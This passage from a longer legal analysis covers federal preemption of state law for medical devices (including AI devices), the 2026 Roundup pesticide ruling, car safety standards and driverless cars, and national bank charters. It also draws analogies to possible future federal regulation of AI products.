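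AI devices may also change after approval. Manufacturers usually need new permission for significant changes, but since 2022 Congress has let the FDA accept a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking permission again. In a drug case, this freedom would tend to help the patient's claim, because the company could have fixed the problem without asking the FDA. It probably would not help in a case about an AI device with premarket approval, because under *Riegel* a state still may not require a change that federal law only allows. A manufacturer that departed from its plan would be more exposed to liability, since the patient could argue that it broke a federal requirement specific to that device.

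The FDA may also reduce its review of some of these products. In September 2026 it published a notice on exempting certain radiology software, including programs that detect disease or flag urgent scans, from 510(k) clearance. An exempt manufacturer would have even less federal review to cite in court, though any special controls for its type of device could still apply.

The FDA had authorised no device that used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). In March the agency gave "breakthrough" status, which is not permission to sell, to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, and in August it asked for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices. Developers of medical chatbots therefore cannot yet say that the FDA has approved their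 products.

Much health software falls outside the device clause. In 2016 Congress removed several kinds from the legal definition of a device, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without treating disease, and some tools that give doctors recommendations whose basis they can check. The clause protects only devices, and only against state requirements that differ from federal ones. A company whose wellness chatbot gives dangerous advice therefore cannot use the clause as a defence, even if it argues that Congress meant to free such products from all regulation.

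## Pesticides: the 2026 Roundup decision

Federal pesticide law contains a preemption clause almost identical to the one for medical devices, but for about 20 years most courts let people sue over missing warnings on pesticide labels. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that on 25 June 2026 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) approval of a label without a cancer warning created a federal requirement that states may not add to.

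### How a pesticide gets its label

Companies may not sell a pesticide in the United States until the EPA registers it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. The EPA reviews the manufacturer's data and proposed label, and may register the product only if it concludes that the pesticide "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects" and that the label complies with the Act. A pesticide is "misbranded", and illegal to sell, if its label is false or misleading or lacks a warning necessary to protect health. The EPA must weigh a pesticide's economic and social benefits against its risks, so registration does not mean that a product is harmless.

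The manufacturer must then use the approved label or risk civil and criminal penalties, and it ordinarily needs the EPA's permission to change the label. It must also report new evidence of harm. The EPA reviews each registration every 15 years, and anyone can petition the agency to change or cancel a registration.

Two neighbouring provisions of the U.S. Code define the authority left to the states. The first lets a state regulate the sale or use of a registered pesticide, as long as it does not permit what federal law prohibits. The second, headed "Uniformity", bars a state from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from those required under" the Act.

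### Parallel claims in *Bates*

The Supreme Court first interpreted this clause in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). Dow had recommended its new weedkiller, Strongarm, for all areas where farmers grow peanuts. Twenty-nine Texas farmers alleged that it badly damaged their crops in the 2000 season by stunting peanuts in a certain type of soil. The federal government had long held that the Act allowed such suits, but The New York Times reported that the Bush administration had reversed that position and sided with Dow.

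The Court allowed the farmers' case to continue. It held that duties to design a reasonably safe product, test it carefully and honour promises to customers are not labelling requirements. A verdict that the company had breached one of these duties might prompt it to change its label but would not require it to.

A duty to warn concerns the label, but the clause bars only state requirements that differ from federal ones, so a state may enforce a duty equivalent to the federal ban on misbranding. The Court sent the warning claims back to the lower courts to decide whether Texas law matched the federal standard. A manufacturer worried that a jury might demand more than federal law does could ask the judge to explain the federal standard to the jury.

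The EPA registered Strongarm without reviewing whether it worked as promised, which was the subject of the farmers' complaint. In 2026 the justices disagreed about how much the lack of review had mattered.

### The Missouri verdict

John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. In 2019 he sued Monsanto, which Bayer had bought the year before, in a Missouri court. The jury found that Monsanto should have warned of the cancer risk and awarded him $1.25 million.

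Scientists and regulators disagree about whether glyphosate, Roundup's traditional active ingredient, causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015. The EPA has concluded since 1991 that it is unlikely to cause cancer in people, and regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union also consider it non-carcinogenic. But in 2022 the Ninth Circuit threw out the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate, and the agency is reviewing the chemical again.

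The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld Durnell's award, reasoning, as in *Bates*, that state and federal law both require adequate warnings. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits and appeals courts in California and Oregon had also let Roundup warning claims proceed, but the Third Circuit held in 2024 that federal law displaced them. The Supreme Court took Durnell's case to settle the disagreement.

### From approval to requirement

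Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion runs as follows:

1. A state duty to warn is a labelling requirement, as both sides agreed.
2. The EPA may approve a label only if it contains every necessary warning. In approving Roundup's label, the agency therefore decided that a cancer warning was unnecessary.
3. EPA regulations oblige manufacturers to use the approved label. Federal law therefore required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning until the EPA approved or ordered a change.
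4. Durnell's claim would have required the warning, so it added to the federal requirement and differed from it.

Durnell objected that the approval of one product's label is not a "requirement" under the clause. Kavanaugh answered that the clause covers requirements imposed "under" the Act, including those the EPA imposes using powers Congress gave it. He also relied on *Riegel*, which he called "dispositive". In that case, the FDA's approval of a single heart catheter had created federal requirements under nearly the same wording.

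The harder question was whether Missouri law required anything that federal law did not. Durnell argued that both required adequate warnings. Kavanaugh thought this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality", and that Missouri's requirement should be compared with the label the EPA had approved. He distinguished *Bates* because the EPA had not reviewed whether Strongarm worked, whereas it does review safety warnings. After this decision, *Bates* is of little help to people who claim that a pesticide's approved label should have warned them of an illness.

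Kavanaugh also thought it unfair to penalise a manufacturer for using the label that the government required. He wrote that if new dangers emerge, the EPA can demand data, order a new warning or cancel the registration, and citizens can petition it to act and challenge a refusal in court. These steps do not compensate someone who is already ill, as Justice Ginsburg had pointed out about medical devices.

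### The dissent

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She conceded that Monsanto's theory had some appeal, since "federal approval should count for something, after all". But the Act provides that registration is never "a defense for the commission of any offense" under it. Registration is only *prima facie* evidence of compliance, which can be rebutted. So a label the EPA has approved can still break federal law. Jackson argued that if a label lacks a necessary warning, a state that punishes the omission imposes no new requirement.

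Her best example involved Roundup itself. In 1999 the EPA approved a label for one Roundup product without a warning that it might leak. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and penalised Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

Kavanaugh did not discuss that case. He thought it "highly doubtful" that the EPA would bring a misbranding case against a company for using its approved label, and cited a government lawyer's assurance that it does not bring such cases. The leak case is hard to reconcile with that assurance, but it does not defeat his whole argument, because an agency's power to revise a requirement does not let states revise it too. In *Riegel*, the Court held the state claims preempted even though the FDA could have withdrawn its approval of the catheter.

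Jackson's argument about *Bates* was stronger. If an approved label ruled out any other warning, the Court would have had no reason to send the farmers' warning claims back to the lower courts. She also rejected the view that *Bates* covered only claims about whether a pesticide works. Soon after *Bates*, the Court had told a lower court to reconsider a safety-warning case against Monsanto in light of that decision.

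The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without the EPA's permission. EPA rules let manufacturers make "minor modifications" by notifying the agency. Jackson found that the EPA had let companies, including a Bayer subsidiary, add state-specific cancer warnings this way at least six times. Kavanaugh replied that warnings about hazards need approval. Even if Monsanto could have added the warning, he wrote, a state that required it would still be imposing a requirement the EPA had not. *Levine* had a different outcome because no express clause protected the drug company.

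### Justice Thomas's doubts

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority opinion in full but doubted that much of the Act is constitutional. He wrote that Congress may regulate commerce among the states, yet the Act governs how people use weedkiller from a local shop in their own backyards. He also objected that Congress had let the EPA write rules whose violation is a crime, and questioned whether agency action can displace state law at all. If a majority adopted that last point, approval defences that depend on agency decisions would become much weaker.

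### What Roundup users can still claim

The ruling bars claims that Roundup's label should have warned of cancer. It did not directly address claims that the product was defectively designed or that Monsanto tested it carelessly, and under *Bates* neither is a labelling claim. Bayer argues that the 2026 decision also bars design claims. That argument is difficult to make while *Bates* stands, unless the alleged defect is really the missing warning.

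It is less certain whether federal law blocks false advertising claims. The clause covers labels and packaging, so a suit over a television advertisement that called Roundup harmless would seem to fall outside its wording. A claim that the advertisement should have mentioned cancer looks more like a warning claim, and Monsanto could argue that it may repeat an approved label in its advertising. Plaintiffs would do better to challenge a specific false statement. EPA regulations already treat words such as "safe" on a pesticide label as false or misleading, so a state claim over the same word would match a federal rule.

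A jury in St. Louis heard the first trial on these remaining theories. Three women with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, one of whom died before the trial, alleged that Roundup was too dangerous to sell. According to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026), their lawyer told jurors that "EPA approval of Roundup doesn't mean that it is safe". Bayer's lawyers pointed to decades of safety reviews by the EPA and other regulators. The jury unanimously found for Bayer on 29 October, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (2026). One verdict does not reliably predict how later juries will decide, but the trial shows that federal approval can help a company as evidence even if it does not bar the claim.

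About 65,000 claims were pending that autumn, and a settlement will probably resolve most of them. On 20 November, a Missouri judge approved a nationwide deal under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that average payments will range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on a person's exposure, age at diagnosis and illness. The deal also covers people who used Roundup before February 2026 and fall ill later. Bayer had proposed it before the Supreme Court ruled, but the ruling made it more attractive to plaintiffs by increasing their risk of getting nothing.

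The settlement could still fail on appeal. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Federal Judge Has 'Grave Concerns' About Missouri Roundup Deal* (2026) reported that the judge overseeing thousands of federal Roundup suits doubted whether a Missouri court could bind people elsewhere who do not yet have cancer. Durnell's case has gone back to the Missouri Court of Appeals, and he told Fortune (2026) that he might bring a new case on other grounds.

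The EPA expects to finish its new review of glyphosate by the end of 2026. If the agency requires a cancer warning, a state could enforce the same requirement for later sales. Claims over earlier sales would still face Kavanaugh's objection to punishing a company for using the label the EPA required.

### When an agency requires nothing

The EPA approved a Roundup label without a cancer warning, but it never issued a rule forbidding one. The Court treated that approval like a regulation stating that the warning was unnecessary. An agency's decision not to require a warning can therefore stop a state from requiring it.

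The same could happen with AI if Congress had a federal office approve the safety notice for each AI model, required developers to use the approved notice, and barred states from requiring anything "in addition to or different from" it. If the office approved a chatbot's notice without a warning about self-harm, a state could not require that warning, however strong the state's evidence for it.

The outcome is less clear if the office had never considered self-harm. Kavanaugh stressed that Monsanto relied on the EPA's "specific determination" about cancer, which suggests that approval would not protect a company against a danger the agency had missed. But he also reasoned that manufacturers must use the approved label and that approval covers all necessary safety warnings, which would protect the company even then. A state would have its best chance if the agency had not reviewed the subject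 at all, as with Strongarm's performance.

The decision rests on an express clause, and the Court did not rule on Monsanto's argument that it could not obey both federal and state law. Kavanaugh noted that several other federal statutes have similar labelling clauses, including those for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and food. Companies in these industries will probably rely on his reasoning too.

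Without such a clause, an agency's decision to require nothing is a much weaker defence. In the 2002 boat safety case, where the federal clause did not cover tort suits, the Court let a man sue an engine manufacturer over his wife's death. The Coast Guard had studied propeller guards and decided not to require them, but that decision alone did not block his suit.

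## Cars and trucks: federal safety standards beside state lawsuits

No federal official approves a new car model before it goes on sale in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes safety standards for brakes, seat belts and other features, and each manufacturer certifies that its cars meet them. NHTSA can test cars later, investigate defects and order recalls.

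A car maker facing a lawsuit therefore can't point to a federal decision about its model, as Monsanto could with its label. It can only argue that the model meets a federal standard and that the standard bars the lawsuit. This argument usually fails. It succeeded in a 2000 Supreme Court case about airbags, and several lower courts applied that ruling too widely over the next decade.

### The two clauses in the car safety statute

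The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, contains a preemption clause and a savings clause. Under the preemption clause, when a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may set its own standard for the "same aspect of performance" only if the two are identical. A state can enforce an identical standard itself, and it can require better performance from vehicles it buys for its own use.

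Under the savings clause, compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", which includes tort law.

The preemption clause applies to a subject only when a federal standard on it is in force. In *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995), the Supreme Court let crash victims sue over trucks without antilock brakes because no federal standard covered the subject. This limit on preemption matters a great deal for driverless cars.

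### The missing airbag: *Geier*

In 1992 Alexis Geier was seriously injured when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. She was wearing her lap and shoulder belts, but the car had no airbag. She and her parents sued Honda under District of Columbia tort law, arguing that the car was unsafe without a driver's airbag. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Honda in *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000; text on FindLaw).

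The Court rejected Honda's argument about the preemption clause. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, reasoned that the savings clause assumes that a good number of tort suits survive, and that hardly any would survive if a jury's verdict counted as a state "standard". He therefore read the preemption clause to cover only state statutes and regulations.

But he also read the savings clause narrowly. In his view, the words "does not exempt" remove only the defence that compliance with a federal standard automatically ends liability. They do not save a suit that actually conflicts with a federal standard. So Geier's case depended on whether a duty to install airbags conflicted with the standard in force when Honda built her car.

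The Department of Transportation issued that standard in 1984. It required "passive restraints", devices such as airbags and automatic seat belts that protect people who take no action themselves. Manufacturers had to put passive restraints in 10% of their 1987 cars, 25% of their 1988 cars, 40% of their 1989 cars and every car built after 1 September 1989. Honda had met the 10% target with other cars.

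The Department had explained at length why it wanted a gradual mix of devices:

- In the 1970s it had accepted a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress forbade the agency to require it. The Department feared a similar backlash if airbags were the only option.
- Airbags could injure people sitting out of position, usually children in small cars.
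- Full frontal airbags would add about $320 to the price of a car, and replacing them would cost about $800, so some owners might not replace them after a crash.
- A mix of devices would show which worked best and give manufacturers time to develop cheaper and safer ones.

Breyer concluded that the duty Geier proposed would have obstructed this plan. It would have required manufacturers to install airbags in every similar car sold in the District of Columbia, when federal law required a passive restraint of any kind in only one car in ten.

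Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Justices David Souter, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. He pointed out that the Act defines a safety standard as a "minimum" and that neither Congress nor the Department had enacted a rule against airbag suits. The 1984 standard favoured airbags, since a car with one counted as 1.5 cars towards the manufacturer's target. Breyer replied that the Department had no need to cap airbags because the main danger was that manufacturers would install too few.

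Geier also asked the Court to consider how much suits like hers would have changed what manufacturers did, and when. By the time she crashed, the phase-in was over, and damages could not have altered the mix of cars that manufacturers had built in 1987. Breyer answered that preemption cases ordinarily assume that companies obey their state-law duties. That assumption lets a court bar a suit because of a conflict that never happened. Stevens had the better argument from the statute's text, but the majority could rely on a detailed public record of what the Department wanted, which few federal standards have.

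Even under *Geier*, an injured person can sue on the ground that a car needed more than a federal minimum. The majority cited the government's view that federal brake rules set only a minimum, so a suit over missing antilock brakes could proceed. It also suggested that a suit might survive if it alleged that one unusual model needed an airbag because of its design.

### A choice that protected no one: *Williamson*

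In 2002 another vehicle struck the Williamson family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. Delbert and Alexa Williamson wore lap-and-shoulder belts and survived. Thanh Williamson, in a rear aisle seat with only a lap belt, died. A later version of the same federal standard let manufacturers fit either kind of belt to that seat. The California courts dismissed the family's suit, reasoning from *Geier* that the suit would take away a choice federal law had given Mazda.

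In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that a federal seat-belt standard did not block a state lawsuit over a lap-only belt. Justice Breyer wrote for the Court. When the Department of Transportation adopted the 1989 version of the standard, it believed lap-and-shoulder belts were safer, expected people to accept them and did not seek a mix of belt types. It let manufacturers choose the belt for inner rear seats mainly because lap-and-shoulder belts cost more to install there.

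The Court held that a judgment about cost does not alone show that an agency meant to stop juries from demanding more. Many, perhaps most, safety rules reflect such a judgment. If they all displaced stricter state duties, those federal minimums would become maximums, and the savings clause would have little effect.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor put the test more sharply in a separate opinion. She wrote that a manufacturer has to show that the agency needed companies to have a choice of designs in order to reach one of its goals. A rule that merely lists two permitted designs is not enough.

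Justice Thomas agreed with the result, but thought the savings clause decided the case on its own. He objected that the regulation's text gave manufacturers a choice in both cases, and that the only difference was the majority's "psychoanalysis" of the regulators. He had a point, because a manufacturer could not have told from the regulation alone which choice would protect it from lawsuits. It would also have had to read the Department's explanation.

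It would also have had to guess what the government would later tell the Court. In both cases the justices gave weight to the government's brief and reached the result the government favoured. An administration may therefore be able to affect state lawsuits without issuing a new rule. That influence has limits. The Court in *Williamson* noted that the Department's views had been consistent, and in *Levine*, the drug case, an agency's sudden change of position had counted against it.

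### Deciding not to regulate: *Sprietsma*

The boat safety case *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) shows why an agency's decision not to regulate rarely blocks a lawsuit. The Illinois Supreme Court had ruled against Jeanne Sprietsma's husband because it took the Coast Guard's 1990 decision not to require propeller guards to mean that no such requirement was appropriate.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling after examining why the Coast Guard had not required guards. An 18-month study had found that guards might prevent cuts but cause blunt injuries, that they slowed boats at higher speeds, and that no simple design suited every boat. The Coast Guard concluded that the accident data did not justify a federal rule. It had not decided that guards were unsafe, or that states should not require them.

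An agency can still displace state law by making an authoritative policy decision that a subject should stay unregulated, but not by declining to issue a rule because it lacks the data.

Mercury Marine lost even though the boat statute restricts state regulators more than the car statute does. Soon after Congress passed the boat statute, the government assumed that it barred state equipment rules even where no federal rule existed, and exempted existing state rules so that they could continue. The car statute leaves states free to set their own rules until a federal standard takes effect.

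### Trucks and the safety exception: *Montgomery*

Trucking has a separate preemption clause, in the Federal Aviation Administration Authorization Act of 1994. It bars state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies and freight brokers, the firms that find truckers for shippers. It did not bar the suit over a towed car. Congress also provided that the clause does not restrict states' "safety regulatory authority" over motor vehicles.

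In December 2017 a truck struck Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer in Illinois, and he lost a leg. The broker C.H. Robinson had arranged the shipment with the trucking company, Caribe Transport II. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Rules Freight Brokers Face State Negligent Hiring Claims*, a law firm's summary, reports that Caribe had a "conditional" federal safety rating, which indicates weak safety controls but lets a company keep operating. Montgomery sued the broker for carelessly hiring Caribe, and two lower courts held that federal law barred the claim.

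On 14 May 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC*. According to Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion assumed, without deciding, that the clause would otherwise bar the claim, so the case depended on the safety exception. The Court held that the broker's duty to choose a trucking company carefully "concerns" motor vehicles because the company's trucks will carry the goods.

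This reading leaves an oddity in the statute. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* notes that another provision bars state regulation of brokers' services within a single state and has no safety exception. The Court conceded that it was unclear why Congress would treat the two provisions differently, but followed the text. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, called the case "close".

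The case has gone back to the Seventh Circuit, and Montgomery still has to prove that the broker was careless. But the ruling exposes other brokers to similar suits. Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court Clears Path for Negligent Hiring Claims Against Transportation Brokers* (2026) reports that nearly 28,000 brokers arrange about a third of US freight. Caribe's federal permission to operate did not protect the broker that hired it. The exception refers to the authority of "a State", but it preserved a private person's lawsuit.

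### Driverless cars under current law

Federal law has no safety standard for the software that drives an automated car. The existing standards still apply, and some assume a human driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars. Until such changes take effect, a company whose car does not meet a standard needs an exemption. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, obtained a two-year exemption in the summer of 2026. In September NHTSA was investigating Tesla's Cybercab robotaxis in Austin, and Techdirt's *Nhtsa stories* attributes the investigation to Tesla's refusal to go through the exemption process.

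Because there is no federal standard on automated driving, the preemption clause leaves states free to regulate it, and they have taken different approaches. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission both regulate robotaxi companies. Texas introduced new safety rules in 2026, after one Waymo robotaxi tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Virginia had no driverless cars on its roads in September 2026, and Pope expected its legislature to consider a bill in 2027 (*Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*, 2026).

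Lawsuits over driverless cars should also survive in most cases. Suppose a passenger drowns because a robotaxi drives into a flooded road. No federal standard covers how the software should handle floods, so a verdict that the car should have stopped would not conflict with one. Even if NHTSA had studied the problem and declined to write a rule, the suit could still proceed under *Sprietsma*.

An exemption might give a company a better defence. If a passenger claimed that an exempt robotaxi should have had a brake pedal, the company could argue that the suit would defeat the purpose of the exemption. Under *Williamson*, the company would have to show that NHTSA wanted companies to remain free to leave pedals out, not merely that it allowed them to. The company may be able to do so if NHTSA granted the exemption to encourage new designs, but the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

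### Bills in Congress

In 2017 a Senate committee unanimously approved the AV START Act, a bill to set national rules for driverless cars, but concern then grew over its broad preemption language. One of its sponsors, Senator Gary Peters, joined a letter asking for clarity that states could still enforce traffic safety laws against driverless cars, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*. The bill never became law.

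Three more recent House bills would each displace some state rules.

| Bill | State rules it would displace | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4661 | Laws requiring a human driver in commercial vehicles | Pending in the House in February, with no Senate counterpart |
| SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) | Laws that stop a manufacturer with a federal "safety case" from making or selling automated vehicles, and some crash-reporting rules | A House Energy and Commerce panel approved it 12–11 on 10 February |
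| BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870) | Possibly some state and local rules on driverless trucks | The House Transportation Committee approved it 62–2 on 22 May |

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway bill, includes the first federal rules for driverless trucks. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether the House would agree on a wider driverless-car law or the Senate would take one up. An advocate for independent truckers told E&E News that he feared manufacturers would certify their own driverless trucks (*Highway bill offers big boost to autonomous trucking*).

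The SELF DRIVE Act would go further for cars. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the draft, though she still expected a bipartisan law. Supporters argue that automated cars will save lives by removing human error, and that national standards would help them spread faster.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a manufacturer with the required safety case could sell its vehicles in states that would otherwise forbid them. States would keep their authority over traffic, registration, inspection, insurance and consumer protection. Manufacturers that comply with the federal rules could still be liable under common law.

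That last provision resembles the clause in *Geier*, so a manufacturer could probably still argue that a particular lawsuit conflicts with a federal rule. The manufacturer would need evidence that the Department had deliberately protected the disputed design choice. Carney (2026) argues in a newspaper column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, that trial lawyers are the biggest obstacle to safer cars. The SELF DRIVE Act would still allow most of their lawsuits.

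State regulators would lose more. A state could still sue a robotaxi company that misled customers about safety, but it might not be able to make the company report its crashes, which are the best evidence that the claims were false. The bill would create a national crash database, which would help states only as far as they could see the data. If the manufacturer writes its own safety case and no federal official has to approve it, that document would override a state's decision to keep the manufacturer's vehicles off the road.

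## National banks: a federal charter against state lending laws

A national bank's federal approval covers the firm itself, whereas approvals for drugs, pesticides and cars cover products. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, grants the bank a charter to operate as a bank and supervises it for as long as it does. The OCC does not approve each loan in advance. Even so, from 2003 it treated the charter as protection from state laws against abusive mortgages, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that mortgage companies owned by national banks were also exempt from state supervision. Congress reversed much of this in 2010, and the OCC is now trying to restore some of the protection.

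### The charter and "visitorial powers"

When Congress passed the National Bank Act in 1864, supporters expected existing banks to exchange their state charters for national ones. But many state banks survived, and state and national banks have competed ever since. A bank can choose its charter, and that choice largely determines which government supervises it.

National banks must still obey most state law. As the Supreme Court observed in 1870, their contracts, property dealings and debt collection depend on it. But states may not supervise them. The Act provides that no national bank "shall be subject to any visitorial powers", except those that federal law authorises or that belong to the courts or Congress. Visitorial powers are powers to inspect and supervise an institution, including by examining its books at any time and for any reason. Historically, the church held these powers over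 its own institutions, and the king held them over civil corporations. The OCC holds them over national banks.

Whether a state's lending law applies to national banks at all is a separate question. The Supreme Court set the test in *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996). Florida had a law against banks selling insurance, but federal law let national banks sell it in small towns. The Court held that a state law does not apply to a national bank if it prevents or significantly interferes with the bank's use of its federal powers. Most later disputes have been about how much interference is significant.

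### Georgia's mortgage law and the OCC's rules

In 1999 North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgages, meaning loans that drain a borrower's wealth through fees and repeated refinancing or that the borrower cannot realistically repay. The law barred lenders from refinancing a home loan without a real benefit to the borrower, and from making high-cost loans without considering whether the borrower could repay. Other states followed, including Georgia, whose Fair Lending Act took effect in October 2002 and had a reputation as the toughest in the country, according to CU Times' *OCC Preempts Georgia Predatory Lending Law, Proposes Preemption Clarifying Rule* (2003).

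National City, a banking group, asked the OCC whether the Georgia law applied to its two national banks and their mortgage subsidiaries. On 31 July 2003 the OCC announced that it did not. Its order also covered every other national bank, as Georgia's banking commissioner told the state's own banks a few days later (Sorrell, 2003, *Effect of Preemption of Georgia Fair Lending Act by the OCC*).

The questions and answers that accompanied the OCC's *Preemption Determination and Order Concerning the Georgia Fair Lending Act* (2003) gave two reasons for the decision. Federal statutes and regulations already displaced much of the Georgia law, and the rest conflicted with national banks' power to make real estate loans. The order itself went further, stating that a state may not limit or put conditions on a power that Congress has granted to national banks. That test is much easier to meet than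 the one in *Barnett*, because almost any lending law puts some condition on lending.

The Comptroller, John D. Hawke Jr., also argued that predatory lending was virtually non-existent among national banks. He said the victims he had met had borrowed from finance companies or through brokers (Lineberry, 2003, *Comptroller Says Banks Not Really the Predatory Problem*). However, First Franklin, one of the National City subsidiaries that had asked for the exemption, specialised in lending to people with weak credit. This kind of lending worried state legislators, though it does not make First Franklin's loans predatory.

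In January 2004 the OCC issued two general rules:

- The first displaced state laws that "obstruct, impair, or condition" a national bank's lending. In their place the OCC applied its own standard, which barred banks from lending against the value of a home without regard to the borrower's ability to repay.
- The second interpreted "visitorial powers" to include lawsuits. State officials could no longer bring enforcement actions against national banks over their banking business, even under state laws that still applied to them.

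All 50 state attorneys general opposed the rules. In *National Bank Act Preemption*, Cayne and Perkins (2004) defended them, arguing that the OCC itself vigorously enforced both federal and state law against national banks. If so, consumers lost little, but the rules left them dependent on a single agency, and banks that disliked its supervision could move to a state charter.

### Protection for subsidiaries: *Watters*

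Wachovia Mortgage, a North Carolina corporation, registered with Michigan in 1997 to make home loans there. It paid an annual fee, filed annual reports and opened its books to state examiners. On 1 January 2003 it became a wholly owned subsidiary of Wachovia Bank, a national bank. Three months later it told Michigan that it was giving up its registration because federal law now displaced the state's requirements. Linda Watters, the state commissioner, replied that the company could no longer lend in Michigan, and Wachovia sued.

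The Supreme Court ruled for Wachovia by five votes to three in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank, N.A.* (2007). Both sides agreed that Michigan could not have applied these rules to the bank itself. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the result should not depend on whether the bank lent directly or through a subsidiary. Congress had given national banks the power to make mortgage loans, the OCC supervised the subsidiary as it did the bank, and inspection by every state in which the company lent would burden that power. She did not need to defer to the OCC's regulation on subsidiaries, because she thought it only confirmed what the Act already provided.

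Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia. He argued that Congress had legislated repeatedly about companies affiliated with national banks, and had let the OCC examine them, but had never extended the ban on state visitation to them. He also noted that nothing suggested the company had changed how it did business when its owner changed.

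Stevens had the better reading of the statute. Ginsburg's practical point has some merit, since a bank could have avoided Michigan's inspectors anyway by making the same loans through an internal department. But Michigan law let the commissioner act on a consumer's complaint when the federal regulator was not pursuing it adequately, and the decision removed that power over every operating subsidiary of a national bank.

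### Supervising a bank and suing it: *Cuomo*

In 2005 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, wrote to several national banks after federal mortgage data suggested that Black and Hispanic borrowers were paying high interest rates more often than white borrowers. He asked for non-public information about the banks' lending "in lieu of subpoena", to find out whether the banks had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The OCC and a banking trade group sued to stop him. The lower courts barred New York from demanding the records and from suing the banks.

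The Supreme Court upheld only half of that order in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), named after Spitzer's successor, Andrew Cuomo. Justice Scalia wrote for a majority of five. Nobody disputed that New York's fair-lending law applied to national banks, but the OCC argued that the state could not enforce it against them.

The Court distinguished between a state supervising a bank and a state suing one. A supervisor can inspect a bank's records on demand, without evidence of wrongdoing. A state that sues must, like any other litigant, state a claim that survives a motion to dismiss, follow the rules on obtaining evidence, and risk penalties if the case is frivolous. A judge can stop it from searching freely through the bank's files. The National Bank Act reserves supervision to the OCC, but its exception for the courts permits ordinary lawsuits. Scalia added that if exclusive supervision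 ruled out enforcement by states, it would also rule out enforcement by other federal agencies, which nobody believed.

Under this rule, the New York attorney general could not demand records by threatening to issue a subpoena on his own authority. He could instead sue, or ask a judge for a search warrant.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the other four justices, thought the term "visitorial powers" was ambiguous and would have deferred to the OCC's reading. He had historical support, since states once exercised visitation over corporations partly through the courts. In 1874, Wisconsin's highest court treated a suit to stop railroads from overcharging passengers as an exercise of that power. But his conclusion depended on the strong deference to agencies that the Court abandoned in *Loper Bright* (2024), so the majority's reading is safer now than in 2009.

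If Congress gave one federal office the sole right to inspect AI developers, in language like the National Bank Act's, a state attorney general could still sue a developer under *Cuomo* for lying to customers about its safety tests. However, she could not demand the test results before suing. She would first need enough evidence from users, former employees or public documents to file a plausible case, and only then could she obtain the developer's records through the court. This would put the state at a real disadvantage when the best evidence is inside the company.

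*Cuomo* also helps only with state laws that still apply. It did nothing for the Georgia law, which the OCC had displaced altogether.

### What the exemption did to lending

By the time the Court decided *Cuomo*, the housing market had collapsed, and researchers were asking whether the OCC's rules had made the collapse worse. They could study the rules' effects by comparing lenders and states, because the rules freed some lenders from state lending laws but not their competitors, and made a difference only in states where those laws were strict.

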